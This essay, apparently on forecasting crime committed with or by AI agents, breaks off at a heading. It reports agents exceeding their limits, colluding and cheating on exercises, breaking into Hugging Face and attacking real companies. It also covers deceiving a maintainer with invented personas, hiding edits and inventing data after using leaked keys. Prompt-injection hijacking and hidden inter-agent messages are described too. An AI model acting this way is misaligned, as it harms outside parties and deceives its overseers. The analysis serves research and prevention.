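Replacing the agent with a script or a person sometimes leaves very little of the crime. Suppose an outsider hides a line of text in a web page telling any reader to send him money, and a shopper's agent obeys. Here the agent to replace is the victim's. A script that only compares prices would ignore the line, and so would most human assistants. A few in a thousand might pay, but the outsider could hardly count on it. This looks like a new opportunity, because the weakness he exploits belongs to the agent.

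The test assumes that somebody wants the crime to happen and could have hired help. No person ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, so it makes little sense to ask whom the agents' principal would otherwise have hired. For cases like this, forecasters need to ask how agents behave instead.

### When a change of price becomes a change of kind

In the invoice example, the fraud failed with hired workers only because they cost too much. An agent that does the same work for a few cents might lead many people to attempt a fraud that nobody would have bothered with before. The offence is legally the same, but classing it as amplified may overlook that it was not worth committing until agents made it cheap.

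An attempt at a crime pays on average when

p × v > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, v is what the offender gains if it does, and c is what the attempt costs him. If p is 0.1% and v is $1,000, the expected gain is 0.001 × $1,000 = $1. The table shows what happens to someone who makes a million attempts at different costs.

| Cost of one attempt | Expected gain from one attempt | Result of a million attempts | Success rate needed to break even |
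|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $1 | Loses $4 million | 1 in 200 |
| $2.00 | $1 | Loses $1 million | 1 in 500 |
| $0.90 | $1 | Makes $100,000 | 1 in about 1,100 |
| $0.05 | $1 | Makes $950,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Suppose a crime brings in about $1 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs $5, nobody who calculates the return will try it, but at $0.05 many people may. The size of the fall in cost is a poor guide to its effect. A cut from $5 to $2 is a 60% reduction, but the crime still loses money, while a cut from $1.10 to $0.90 is only 18% and makes it profitable.

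Whether cheaper fraud counts as a new opportunity depends on who was safe before. At $5 an attempt, people from whom a fraudster could expect to get $1 were protected because targeting them lost money. At $0.05 an attempt, targeting them is profitable. This fits the definition of a new opportunity even though the law against fraud is centuries old. A reasonable rule is to call a crime amplified if it already paid and now pays better, and to call it a new opportunity if the lower cost makes it profitable against a group of people whom almost nobody attacked before.

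Email has already made an old fraud cheaper. Lusthaus traces the advance-fee emails of around 2000, which promised a fortune in return for a small payment, to earlier campaigns on paper. Each letter needed a stamp, but an extra email cost almost nothing. By 2007 Wall was using spam as his standard example of a true cybercrime, and the United States and the European Union had made it an offence in its own right. Before email, the price of postage had arguably helped to limit unsolicited bulk mail, as those laws were later meant to.

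Lower costs can also weaken the guardians. *The internet and its opportunities for cybercrime* (Koops, 2010) describes "salami techniques", in which a thief steals tiny sums from many accounts. A thief who takes half a cent from each of ten thousand bank accounts, and does so a thousand times, gets $50,000, while each customer loses only $5. Koops argues that such small losses give victims less reason to report a crime and the authorities less reason to investigate it. If agents make it profitable to steal small sums from many people, the police may give each theft less attention than they did when thieves had to choose richer victims.

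### Why most possible attacks never happen

The threshold is also a reason to doubt alarming forecasts. Most crimes that people can imagine an agent committing will probably never become common, because they will never be profitable.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) began *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by asking why everyone isn't hacked every day. About two billion people were then using the internet. One survey found that 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, yet an estimated fewer than 5% of people had an account hijacked each year. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, nearly all of these people should have been hacked.

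Their explanation is that criminals attack many people at once, and such an attack has to pay on average. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, so a criminal who learns the name may occasionally get into a bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The few who could be robbed this way are safe because finding them among everyone else is expensive.

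Many dog owners post pictures of their pets with the names underneath, and an agent could search a million public profiles for names to try as passwords or security answers. The cost of labour used to protect people from this, so forecasters could usefully review the attacks that security researchers once dismissed as too much work and check which still are.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) adds that c has to cover every cost, including those of finding victims and turning stolen access into money. He thinks this cost is the main limit on attackers and is never quite zero. If it were zero, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and there would be much more spam than there is.

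Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, in which reaching twice as many people adds very little to the cost, from those that need effort for each victim. Mass phishing is scalable, but a long con by email is not, because someone has to write the replies. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attackers who spend effort on each victim have to concentrate on unusually valuable ones and ignore nearly everybody else. An agent that writes the replies doesn't make the con scalable, since twice as many conversations still cost about twice as much in computing time. But if each conversation costs a few cents, attackers no longer have to ignore the less valuable victims.

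Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed that as victims get rarer, the share of them that a criminal can profitably attack falls sharply, because they become harder to identify. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would fall for a fraud and that the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts. Herley calculates that the criminal must find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among likely victims than among other people (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Hardly any feature is that informative, and the criminal can't learn what his victims have in common until he has found a good number of them.

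By the same calculation, a cheap enough agent would remove the criminal's need to choose targets. With a gain of $1,000 and a cost of $5 per attempt, he needs one success in 200, so the feature he selects by has to be 50 times more common among victims than in the general population. At $0.05 he needs only one in 20,000, and one person in 10,000 would be a victim even if he chose at random. He can approach everyone and use the responses to decide whom to approach next time.

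Cashing out is another obstacle, and agents may reduce it less. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recall. Herley says a mule can make one or two transfers before they start to bounce. In the example above, a million attempts produce 1,000 successes, so at two transfers each the criminal needs 500 mules. If the mules and the reversed payments together take 60% of the proceeds, v falls to $400 and the expected gain to $0.40. An attempt that costs $0.05 is still profitable, but one that costs $0.50 no longer is. Herley's evidence is about a decade old, and Lusthaus lists cryptocurrency wallets among the ways mules now move money, so the obstacle may be smaller than it was.

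The expected gain can change as well. If a thousand criminals buy the same agent, each potential victim hears from many of them and gets warier. If the success rate dropped from 0.1% to 0.004%, the expected gain would be $0.04, and attempts costing $0.05 would lose money. Defenders can also raise c. Herley mentions an old proposal to charge a small sum for each email, and a charge of $1 for every message to a stranger would wipe out the profit in this example. He also suggests phantom bank accounts that waste an attacker's effort, though these would deter attackers less when their agents' time costs almost nothing. The threshold is therefore better for predicting whether people will start attempting a crime than how much of it there will be a few years later.

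It also covers only crimes for money. Herley discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts, wiped several of his devices and gained nothing financially. When the motive is revenge, politics or fun, v is whatever the act is worth to the offender, which a forecaster can't look up. A lower c should still lead to more attempts.

### A decision table

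The questions below go in order, and the first one that gives a label ends the search.

| Question | If yes | If no | Example that gets a label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some person want the crime to happen? | Go on | Unsanctioned action by an agent | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Could a simple script do nearly all of it? | Older automated crime, so leave it out | Go on | Random purchases on the dark web |
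| Could one accomplice do it on a worthwhile scale? | Amplified crime | Go on | The phone call in the chief executive's voice |
| Could hired or forced workers do it at a profit? | Amplified crime | Go on | Scams from fraud factories |
| Could workers do it, but only at a loss? | New opportunity if agents bring c below p × v, otherwise not yet a crime to forecast | New opportunity, if agents can do it at all | Long cons on people with little money |

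Several of these answers are estimates, because nobody publishes the wages of fraud workers or the success rate of an untried con. Forecasters should write down the figures they assumed. They should also redo the last row when prices change, because a crime that is unprofitable this year may become profitable next year without any new invention.

Agents may also affect the steps of a single crime differently. Lusthaus describes gangs that use malicious software to rob bank accounts, with one team writing the software, another infecting computers and a third managing the mules who move the stolen money. An agent might replace the first two teams but not the third. In that case the forecaster does better to label each step separately, since the step that agents can't do will probably limit the whole crime.

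### Is novelty only a matter of degree?

Lusthaus would probably object to the table. He reviewed two decades of research on cybercrime and concluded that the line between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime is largely an illusion in practice. Many seemingly technical schemes built on malicious software are bank fraud or extortion, and they depend on people who trick users into infecting their own machines. He defines cybercrime as crime that uses digital technology in a significant way, and draws no firm boundary between its types or between it and other crime. Wall himself treated his groups as points on a spectrum.

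Separating new crimes from old ones has also done some damage. Lusthaus reports that some jurisdictions gave the "true" cybercrimes to specialist units and left online fraud to ordinary fraud teams, which often avoid cyber investigations. Forecasters could easily repeat this mistake by concentrating on exotic agent crimes while plain fraud accounts for most of the losses.

This objection is largely right, and the best response is to attach a number to the label. A forecaster can estimate what share of the expected losses would remain if offenders had to use the best substitute for an agent. The crime is old for most purposes if 90% would remain, and new if 5% would. At 50%, neither label is very informative, so the forecaster should give the figure instead. The figure is a guess, but it is easier to dispute than an adjective.

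The profit threshold is also a reason to keep some form of the distinction. The cost of an attempt can fall smoothly while the number of attempts jumps, because few attempts are profitable until c drops below p × v. In practice, victims differ in how much they have and how easily they believe a stranger, so the number will rise steeply rather than all at once. It would still be a mistake to predict the number of crimes by extrapolating linearly from the cost.

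### How broadly to describe the crime

Whether a crime counts as new also depends on how broadly the forecaster describes it. Planting text that misleads a shopping agent is an old crime if he describes it as "tricking somebody's assistant into handing over money". If he describes it as "instructions in a web page that make software pay a stranger", nobody could have committed it until software could read and pay. Any crime is new if described in enough detail, and none is new if described only in terms of greed and deceit, the kind of broad description that Grabosky's argument relied on.

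Official categories don't reliably separate new crimes from old ones. The European Commission's definition of cybercrime, which Lusthaus quotes, lists phishing both as a crime specific to the internet and as a form of online fraud. New laws are no better as a guide, because Lusthaus argues that legislators who create an offence are often banning a new tool for the same behaviour. The United States has separate laws on mail fraud and wire fraud, and a forecaster who counted every new law as a new crime would count wire fraud as new, even though fraud existed before the telegraph.

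Routine activity theory suggests a less arbitrary way to describe a crime, which is by the protection it gets past. If the measures that stop the old version also stop the new one, they are the same crime for a forecaster's purposes. A firm that telephones its suppliers before paying an unfamiliar invoice is protected whether a person or an agent wrote the invoice. That phone call would not protect a shopper whose agent reads a poisoned web page and pays in the same second. By this test, timesharing also created a new opportunity, because a stronger lock on the computer room would not have kept out a user at a terminal.

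Some cases will remain unclear. In these, the forecaster can describe the crime both broadly and narrowly, and report both answers if they differ. Koops asked whether players stealing one another's imaginary swords in virtual worlds marked the start of a fourth generation of cybercrime, beyond the three that Wall had described. The writers he reviewed mostly thought not, and were inclined to treat the theft as a traditional offence if the victim had suffered some real harm.

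## What delegating to an agent changes for an offender

Forecasters need a list of candidate crimes before they can sort them into amplified crimes and new opportunities. Films and news stories mostly supply memorable ones. Forecasters can get a longer list, which includes more mundane crimes, by going through the causes of crime one at a time and asking whether agents change each of them.

### Ekblom's eleven causes

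Ekblom developed his list of the causes of crime while trying to classify some 2,000 local projects in Safer Cities, a British crime prevention programme, because no existing scheme could describe them all (*Organised Crime and the Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity Framework*, 2003). He later named his scheme the Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity. *Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity* (2008) lists eleven immediate causes of crime, each with a matching way to block it. More remote causes, such as a bad upbringing or a rise in the price of car parts, can lead to a crime only through one of the eleven.

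Ekblom had already turned the causes of crime into questions that a planner can ask about any new product, law or service. The first six concern the offender, and the other five concern the situation.

| Cause | Question about a new technology |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to crime | Will it encourage lasting attitudes or habits that favour crime? |
| Lack of resources to avoid crime | Will it deprive people of the skills to settle arguments or earn a living? |
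| Readiness to offend | Will it put people under stress, in debt or in conflict? |
| Resources for crime | Will it supply tools, knowledge, skills or collaborators? |
| Decision to offend | Will it lower the risk or effort, raise the reward, or reduce shame and guilt? |
| Presence in the situation | Will it bring offenders to their targets, or help them leave no traces? |
| Target | Will it create targets, or make existing ones more attractive or vulnerable? |
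| Target enclosure | Will it make safes, buildings or firewalls easier to enter? |
| Wider environment | Will it make a neighbourhood or a financial network easier to hide in? |
| Crime preventers | Will it discourage or weaken people who could stop the crime? |
| Crime promoters | Will it encourage or equip people who make crime easier for others? |

Routine activity theory, with its offender, target and guardian, covers much of what delegating to an agent changes. Ekblom adds promoters, who help offenders through carelessness or on purpose, such as a dealer who buys phones without asking where they came from. He also thinks criminologists have neglected the resources offenders use. One of his examples is the Gator Grip, a mail-order spanner that fits a bolt of any shape. Public buildings had relied on oddly shaped bolts to stop thieves from removing fittings, and the spanner made that protection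 useless. An AI agent is also a general-purpose tool, so a forecaster can look for protections that work only because getting past them takes too much tedious effort.

Agents probably have the least direct effect on the first three causes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise", and Chail was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. That was a chatbot rather than an agent, and one mentally ill man is weak evidence of a general effect. Lost work may matter more, since Ekblom counts unemployment among the factors that make people ready to offend. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found members complaining in 2026 that freelance software work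 was becoming scarce. Some people on these forums already combine low-paid jobs with fraud. If losing work to agents pushes more of them towards fraud, the crimes will be ordinary ones, and a forecaster who considered only what agents can do would miss them.

### Skills, labour and stamina

Ekblom's resources for crime include skills, inside knowledge, tools, physical strength and trusted collaborators. Maras (2026) writes in *AI crime* that criminals use AI to work more efficiently, reach more people, hide what they do and enter illicit markets that used to be closed to them. Stamina is also a resource for crime. A romance fraud can take months of daily messages, and someone running twenty of them gets tired, mixes up names and needs time off. An agent could keep all twenty going without a break.

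The evidence that AI gives offenders skills they lack is weaker than one might expect. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million forum and chat posts for discussions of AI, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners got little use from AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts, while people who could already program used the tools for routine jobs such as checking for errors. Most cybercrime relies on old, shared tools, so an inability to write new code seldom held beginners back. Many more forum members began using AI for programming in the first half of 2026, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

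Hughes and colleagues found AI replacing labour mainly in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance fraud. In these cases AI amplified existing crimes. The study drew on forums that attract small-time offenders, so it can't show much about organised gangs or government hackers.

Agents can't drive a van or collect a parcel, but Krook points out that they can pay someone who can. An agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance site such as Fiverr could hire people and send them instructions. A site called RentAHuman exists for this purpose. One listing from February 2026 offered a job handing a man a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. The site discloses little about its funding, and some users call it a scam, so it is evidence that such a service can exist rather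 than that many agents employ people.

Krook worries that an agent could use such sites to split a crime among "innocent agents", the legal term for people who don't know they are taking part in one. To prepare a bank robbery, it might pay one person to rent a van, another to drive it and a third to teach its principal to pick locks. Whoever uses such helpers is still guilty. In the old English case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. A human organiser could post the same jobs, so delegation makes this crime easier but not new.

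### Distance from the act

Ekblom includes shame and guilt among the things an offender weighs, and lists the ability to overcome moral inhibitions as a resource for crime, alongside weapons and transport. Delegation might reduce guilt because someone or something else commits the act.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to AI. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and were paid according to the rolls reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

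| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Program with rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program with training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

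In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the program will make it. But the researchers had not expected honesty to fall among rule writers too, since writing rules left people hardly any way to deny the lie.

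The 15% figure is close to what random choice would produce. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have appeared dishonest 86% of the time. But random choice can't explain everything. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit. That is at least 28% of the whole group, compared with the 14% expected by chance. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

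The results were different when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people do with agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human helper and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked this of people about as often as of machines. Human helpers carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. Of the 390 participants, 55 asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. At these rates, GPT-4 would carry out about 51 of those 55 requests, and human helpers about 23.

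The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 carried out 61%. Other models also obeyed most of these requests. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's request that explicitly forbade misreporting. A company could add such a sentence automatically, but it would need a different one for each kind of dishonesty. General reminders about fairness did little to stop the three newer models in the die-roll game. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates may not apply to current agents.

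Cheating in the die-roll game broke no law, and because the true rolls added up to 35, a participant who reported ten sixes gained only 25 cents at the researchers' expense. Köbis and colleagues defend the game by citing other studies in which it predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but these are petty acts by ordinary people. A forecaster can therefore learn more from these experiments about padded insurance claims than about extortion, and very little about professional fraudsters, who are presumably already used to the guilt.

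The result may also depend on the game. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group risks losing its money unless the members pay enough into a shared fund. The paper also cites an older experiment in which people who delegated a decision about giving money to someone else tended to choose those who would give the least, so AI isn't the only thing that creates moral distance. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of those who had tried delegating by written instruction said they would rather do the task themselves in future. A forecaster can reasonably assume that vague goals invite cheating and that machines refuse less often than people, but shouldn't rely on the size of these effects in the experiments.

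Delegation could also make offenders easier to catch. A taxpayer who hints to his accountant that he would like a lower bill leaves no record, but if he types the hint to an agent, the company that runs it may keep a log. Krook expects prosecutors to use such logs as evidence. No company will have a log if the offender runs the model on his own computer.

### Agents that hold money and authority

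An agent that books flights needs a way to pay for them, and one that answers email needs access to the mailbox. People who delegate such tasks to an agent therefore give it card details, passwords and permission to act in their name, all of which are valuable to offenders.

Ekblom uses the criminologist Ron Clarke's description of the goods that thieves prefer, which are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. An agent with a payment card is valuable, and it is available at any hour to anyone who can put text where the agent will read it. But the thief doesn't need to remove or conceal anything. He only needs the agent to follow, once, instructions he has planted in something it reads, which makes it a hijacked agent. Disposal is still a problem, because he has to cash out.

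If a shopkeeper locks cash in a safe and hires a watchman, a thief has to defeat both. An agent with a payment card both holds access to the money and guards it, so an offender has only the agent to defeat. In Ekblom's terms, the agent changes the target, the enclosure and the preventer together, which is a good sign that the criminal opportunity is new.

A forecaster who wants to know whether existing protections will work should treat the hijacking of AI systems as new. *The New Actor* takes the opposite view. It argues that crimes against AI systems keep the basic structure of cybercrime, because a human intends the crime, collects the proceeds and faces the punishment. This is true and matters to a court, but it doesn't show whether existing protections will work.

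Some crimes against agents are not new. Coding assistants sometimes invent names for software packages, and Hughes and colleagues mention the risk that criminals will register those names and wait for someone's assistant to download what they put there. This is an amplified crime, because criminals have long registered misspelt package names to catch careless programmers.

Offenders may also feel less guilt about deceiving an agent than a person. The paper on the collective risk dilemma cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a human. Someone who would be embarrassed to lie to a shop assistant about a parcel never arriving may be willing to lie to the shop's agent. False refund claims are an old offence, but the use of agents could make them more common.

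### Fear, fatigue and conscience

Ekblom's preventers include anyone who makes a crime less likely, whether they act before or after it happens. One way he lists to strengthen them is to protect witnesses and informants. He also recommends making it harder for criminal organisations to recruit, grow and work efficiently. These measures rely on gangs being made up of people, who may back out.

The compliance rates that Köbis and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much protection comes from offenders needing human helpers, who can refuse. If a fraud needs five human helpers and each has a 42% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3%. With five AI agents at 93% each, it is about 70%. Both figures are only illustrations, because gangs don't recruit at random from an online research panel, and copies of the same model tend to give the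 same answer, so five copies would probably all agree or all refuse. If they refuse, the offender can reword the request or try another model, whereas a human recruit who refuses may go to the police.

The agent's developer partly replaces the missing accomplices as a check on the offender. In Felson's terms, its safeguards make it a handler for millions of people it has never met. These safeguards work to some extent. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly used mainstream AI products and needed increasingly elaborate methods to get round the safeguards. They suggest tracking the price of services that bypass safeguards, since a high price would mean that the safeguards are still hard to beat. Models that people can download and run themselves don't have this handler.

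Some safeguards depend on offenders avoiding extra effort. Security software detects mass fraud partly by looking for repetition, such as the same phrases and website templates used thousands of times. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI can vary the text enough to make this kind of detection less effective. Fraudsters could always have written every message from scratch, but it was too much work. AI therefore amplifies an existing crime, and forecasters should expect filters that look for repetition to get worse.

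### Agents that deal with other agents

When two agents negotiate a price or exchange documents, there may be no person present. Ekblom's questions about the wider environment and the preventers apply here, and it isn't obvious who would act as the place manager.

Campedelli describes two ways interacting agents could produce crime, one of which is through systems that people deliberately build for illegal purposes. He calls these systems "maliciously aligned". A single malicious agent might join a network of legitimate ones and influence them, or every agent in the system might have a criminal task. In his example of the second kind, one agent looks for susceptible people on social media, another befriends them, a third obtains their passwords and a fourth moves their money. He thinks small, cheap models could put such systems within reach of mid-level gangs and even individuals.

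The other channel is "unplanned emergent deviance", harmful behaviour that develops from interactions between agents that nobody designed for it. Campedelli imagines a network of legitimate AI investment assistants that find legal loopholes or deceptive ways to use their clients' money. Such behaviour is harder to predict than a planned fraud because it may appear only under particular conditions, and harder to prosecute because no person ordered it.

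How a forecaster can look for a crime depends on whether someone planned it. For a planned fraud, the forecaster can ask what the agent's builders want, what the fraud would cost them and whether an ordinary gang could do the same, but these questions can't be asked about unplanned crimes. Campedelli warns that theories of how people learn crime from each other may not apply to agents, because agents have no guilt or empathy and may imitate one another much faster than people do.

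The evidence that agents make new crimes possible is mixed. German petrol stations used pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without an agreement to do so, but that software was much simpler than today's agents, so the harm is not new to them. In laboratories, researchers have shown that GPT-4 agents can hide messages to each other in normal-looking text, and that malicious instructions can spread through a network of language models like a computer worm. The spread of malicious instructions is a reasonable candidate for a new crime, though under a broad description it is still a worm. Ordinary worms exploit software faults that engineers can repair, but an agent that reads other agents' messages may pass on a harmful instruction without any such fault.

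### Which crimes change first

Campedelli expects fraud, hacking and other digital crimes to change first, because offenders can commit them entirely through networks that already contain a lot of AI. He expects burglary, robbery and assault to take longer because they require a physical body. He proposes judging how soon a crime is likely to change by whether it needs physical abilities beyond those of current AI systems, and whether people outside the armed forces and research laboratories can realistically get the equipment. Killing is also physical, but armed forces already use weaponised drones, so the risk there depends mainly on whether these weapons reach criminals, as military firearms and explosives have.

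Krook would object to Campedelli's order because an agent that can hire people can already commit physical crimes without a robot. The objection is partly right, but hired people bring back the protection that delegation removed. The van driver can get suspicious, remember a face, or keep the messages and show them to the police. Campedelli's order probably holds for crimes that need a person to do something obviously wrong, such as breaking a window, but it is less reliable for crimes whose physical part looks innocent, such as collecting a parcel or visiting an address to see whether anyone is home.

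### A table of candidates

The table lists the candidates from each of Ekblom's causes that agents seem to change. The verdicts are provisional and depend on how an agent compares with a script, an accomplice or a hired workforce, and on whether the crime is profitable.

| Candidate | Element that changed | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud and theft by people who lost work to agents | Readiness to offend: less income | Amplified |
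| Long cons on people with little money | Resources: cheap labour and stamina | New, if an attempt costs less than it brings in |
| One person running a fraud that used to need a gang | Resources and preventers: no accomplices to pay or trust | Amplified |
| A crime split among hired people who don't know the plan | Resources and promoters: a cheap organiser and unwitting helpers | Amplified |
| Padded claims and false tax returns from an agent with a vague goal | Decision: less guilt and fewer refusals | Amplified |
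| False refund claims to customer service agents | Decision: no person to feel guilty about | Amplified |
| Mass fraud in which every message is different | Preventers: filters that look for repetition | Amplified |
| Hijacking an agent to take its principal's money or data | Target, enclosure and preventers: one agent is all three | New |
| Registering software names that coding assistants invent | Target: assistants that download what they invented | Amplified |
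| Harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent | Wider environment: agents that act on each other's messages | New if described narrowly, otherwise a computer worm |
| Price-fixing by pricing software | Wider environment: sellers' programs that react to each other | Older automated harm |

Some verdicts could easily change. For example, if one person running a fraud that used to require a gang can also profitably defraud people no gang would have bothered with, that part of the fraud belongs in the row about long cons.

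### Possible crimes and likely ones

The main weakness of the method is that filling the table took very little evidence. Eleven causes and twenty everyday uses of agents give 220 combinations, and an imaginative person could find a crime for most of them. Ekblom developed his framework to describe the causes of crime, which it does well, but a cause can be present without anyone acting on it. He admitted that speculating about future crime is easy, and thought it hardest to foresee how an outside threat will combine with a change that an organisation is planning itself. A forecaster who considers each cause separately will tend to miss such combinations, for example a bank that lets agents make instant payments just as criminals learn to hijack the agents.

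Hughes and colleagues criticise research on AI crime for a similar reason. They note that many studies show what a skilled team can make a model do in a laboratory, and consider this a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They compare it to Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting a computer's memory that security researchers know well but that plays almost no part in everyday cybercrime, because it is complicated and criminals have simpler methods that already work.

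A six-stage model describes how a criminal technique spreads. The right conditions must exist, and offenders must get over the barriers to entry and find a way to grow. They must then deal with bottlenecks, face few effective defenders and avoid saturating the market. Ekblom's questions mostly concern the conditions, barriers and defenders, and are much less useful for judging growth and saturation, which often decide whether a crime becomes common. Romance fraudsters on the forums, for example, reported that automated messages had made victims more suspicious, and some were going back to real conversations with fewer people.

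The forum evidence gives the least support to the most interesting rows of the table. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of AI use in old schemes that earn little per victim, but no discussion of truly new markets or targets beyond speculation about the news. Apart from a few remarks about badly built websites, nobody described exploiting the AI systems that companies had adopted. Hughes and colleagues also saw no market for agents that would run the logistics of a criminal business, although they would have expected guides or services to appear by then.

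Some people may be hijacking agents for money without appearing in the data. The data end in July 2026 and leave out most professional criminals, who have little reason to post a method that works.

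## Harm that no person ordered

Nearly all the candidates so far start with a person who wants something, usually money. In the summer of 2026, though, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI agents in their tests had attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. A person who did the same things would probably face several criminal charges. These attacks are the strongest candidate for a new kind of crime because no person wanted them to happen, but for the same reason they may not legally be crimes.

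### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on exercises in attacking software, intending each to work alone in a closed environment. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for ways to cheat on them found a place where they could leave messages for one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

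The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their exercises, but they expected an automatic scorer to reject any answer they had got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, while Hugging Face's own investigators thought they were after the answers. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Lemieux and Abouzeid, the scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, which makes the attack look rather pointless.

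In some ways the agents worked like a criminal organisation, although a human one would find it hard to recruit 700 members in a weekend. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to give up their own exercises to run experiments that would help the rest.

More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. Many acknowledged in their reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a task, that the attack was unethical or outside their task. A few refused to take part. If a human burglar had written something similar before a break-in, it would be strong evidence for the prosecution.

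Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. Without that connection, the break-in might still look like the work of unknown criminals who used AI. Some unsolved hacks may therefore also be ones that no person ordered, and forecasters have no good way to tell how many.

### The tests at AISI and Anthropic

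The AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case on 28 July. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no real-world harm has come to light, but in several cases this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

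| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is alarming, but the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct, so that can't be the whole explanation.

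Anthropic's four incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner. Anthropic described three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found the fourth in August. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading its users' data and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

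Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and reran the model from points in the middle of the incident. The model continued when the edits made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It resembles the legal concept of wilful blindness, in which a person deliberately avoids reaching an inconvenient conclusion.

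Another Anthropic model stopped when it realised that it was attacking real accounts, but it continued in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, though the newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case.

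All these agents had instructions to hack something, so the incidents are a poor guide to ordinary use. Two of the less famous cases that Lemieux and Abouzeid collected are a better guide, because the agents were doing harmless office work. In one, the research laboratory Transluce found that agents in training had probed three public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary downloads failed. None of the probes succeeded. In the other, an OpenAI model that had to find county earnings figures searched for other people's leaked access keys and logged in with one. It still couldn't find the figures, so it invented nine values.

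### Which theories of crime fit

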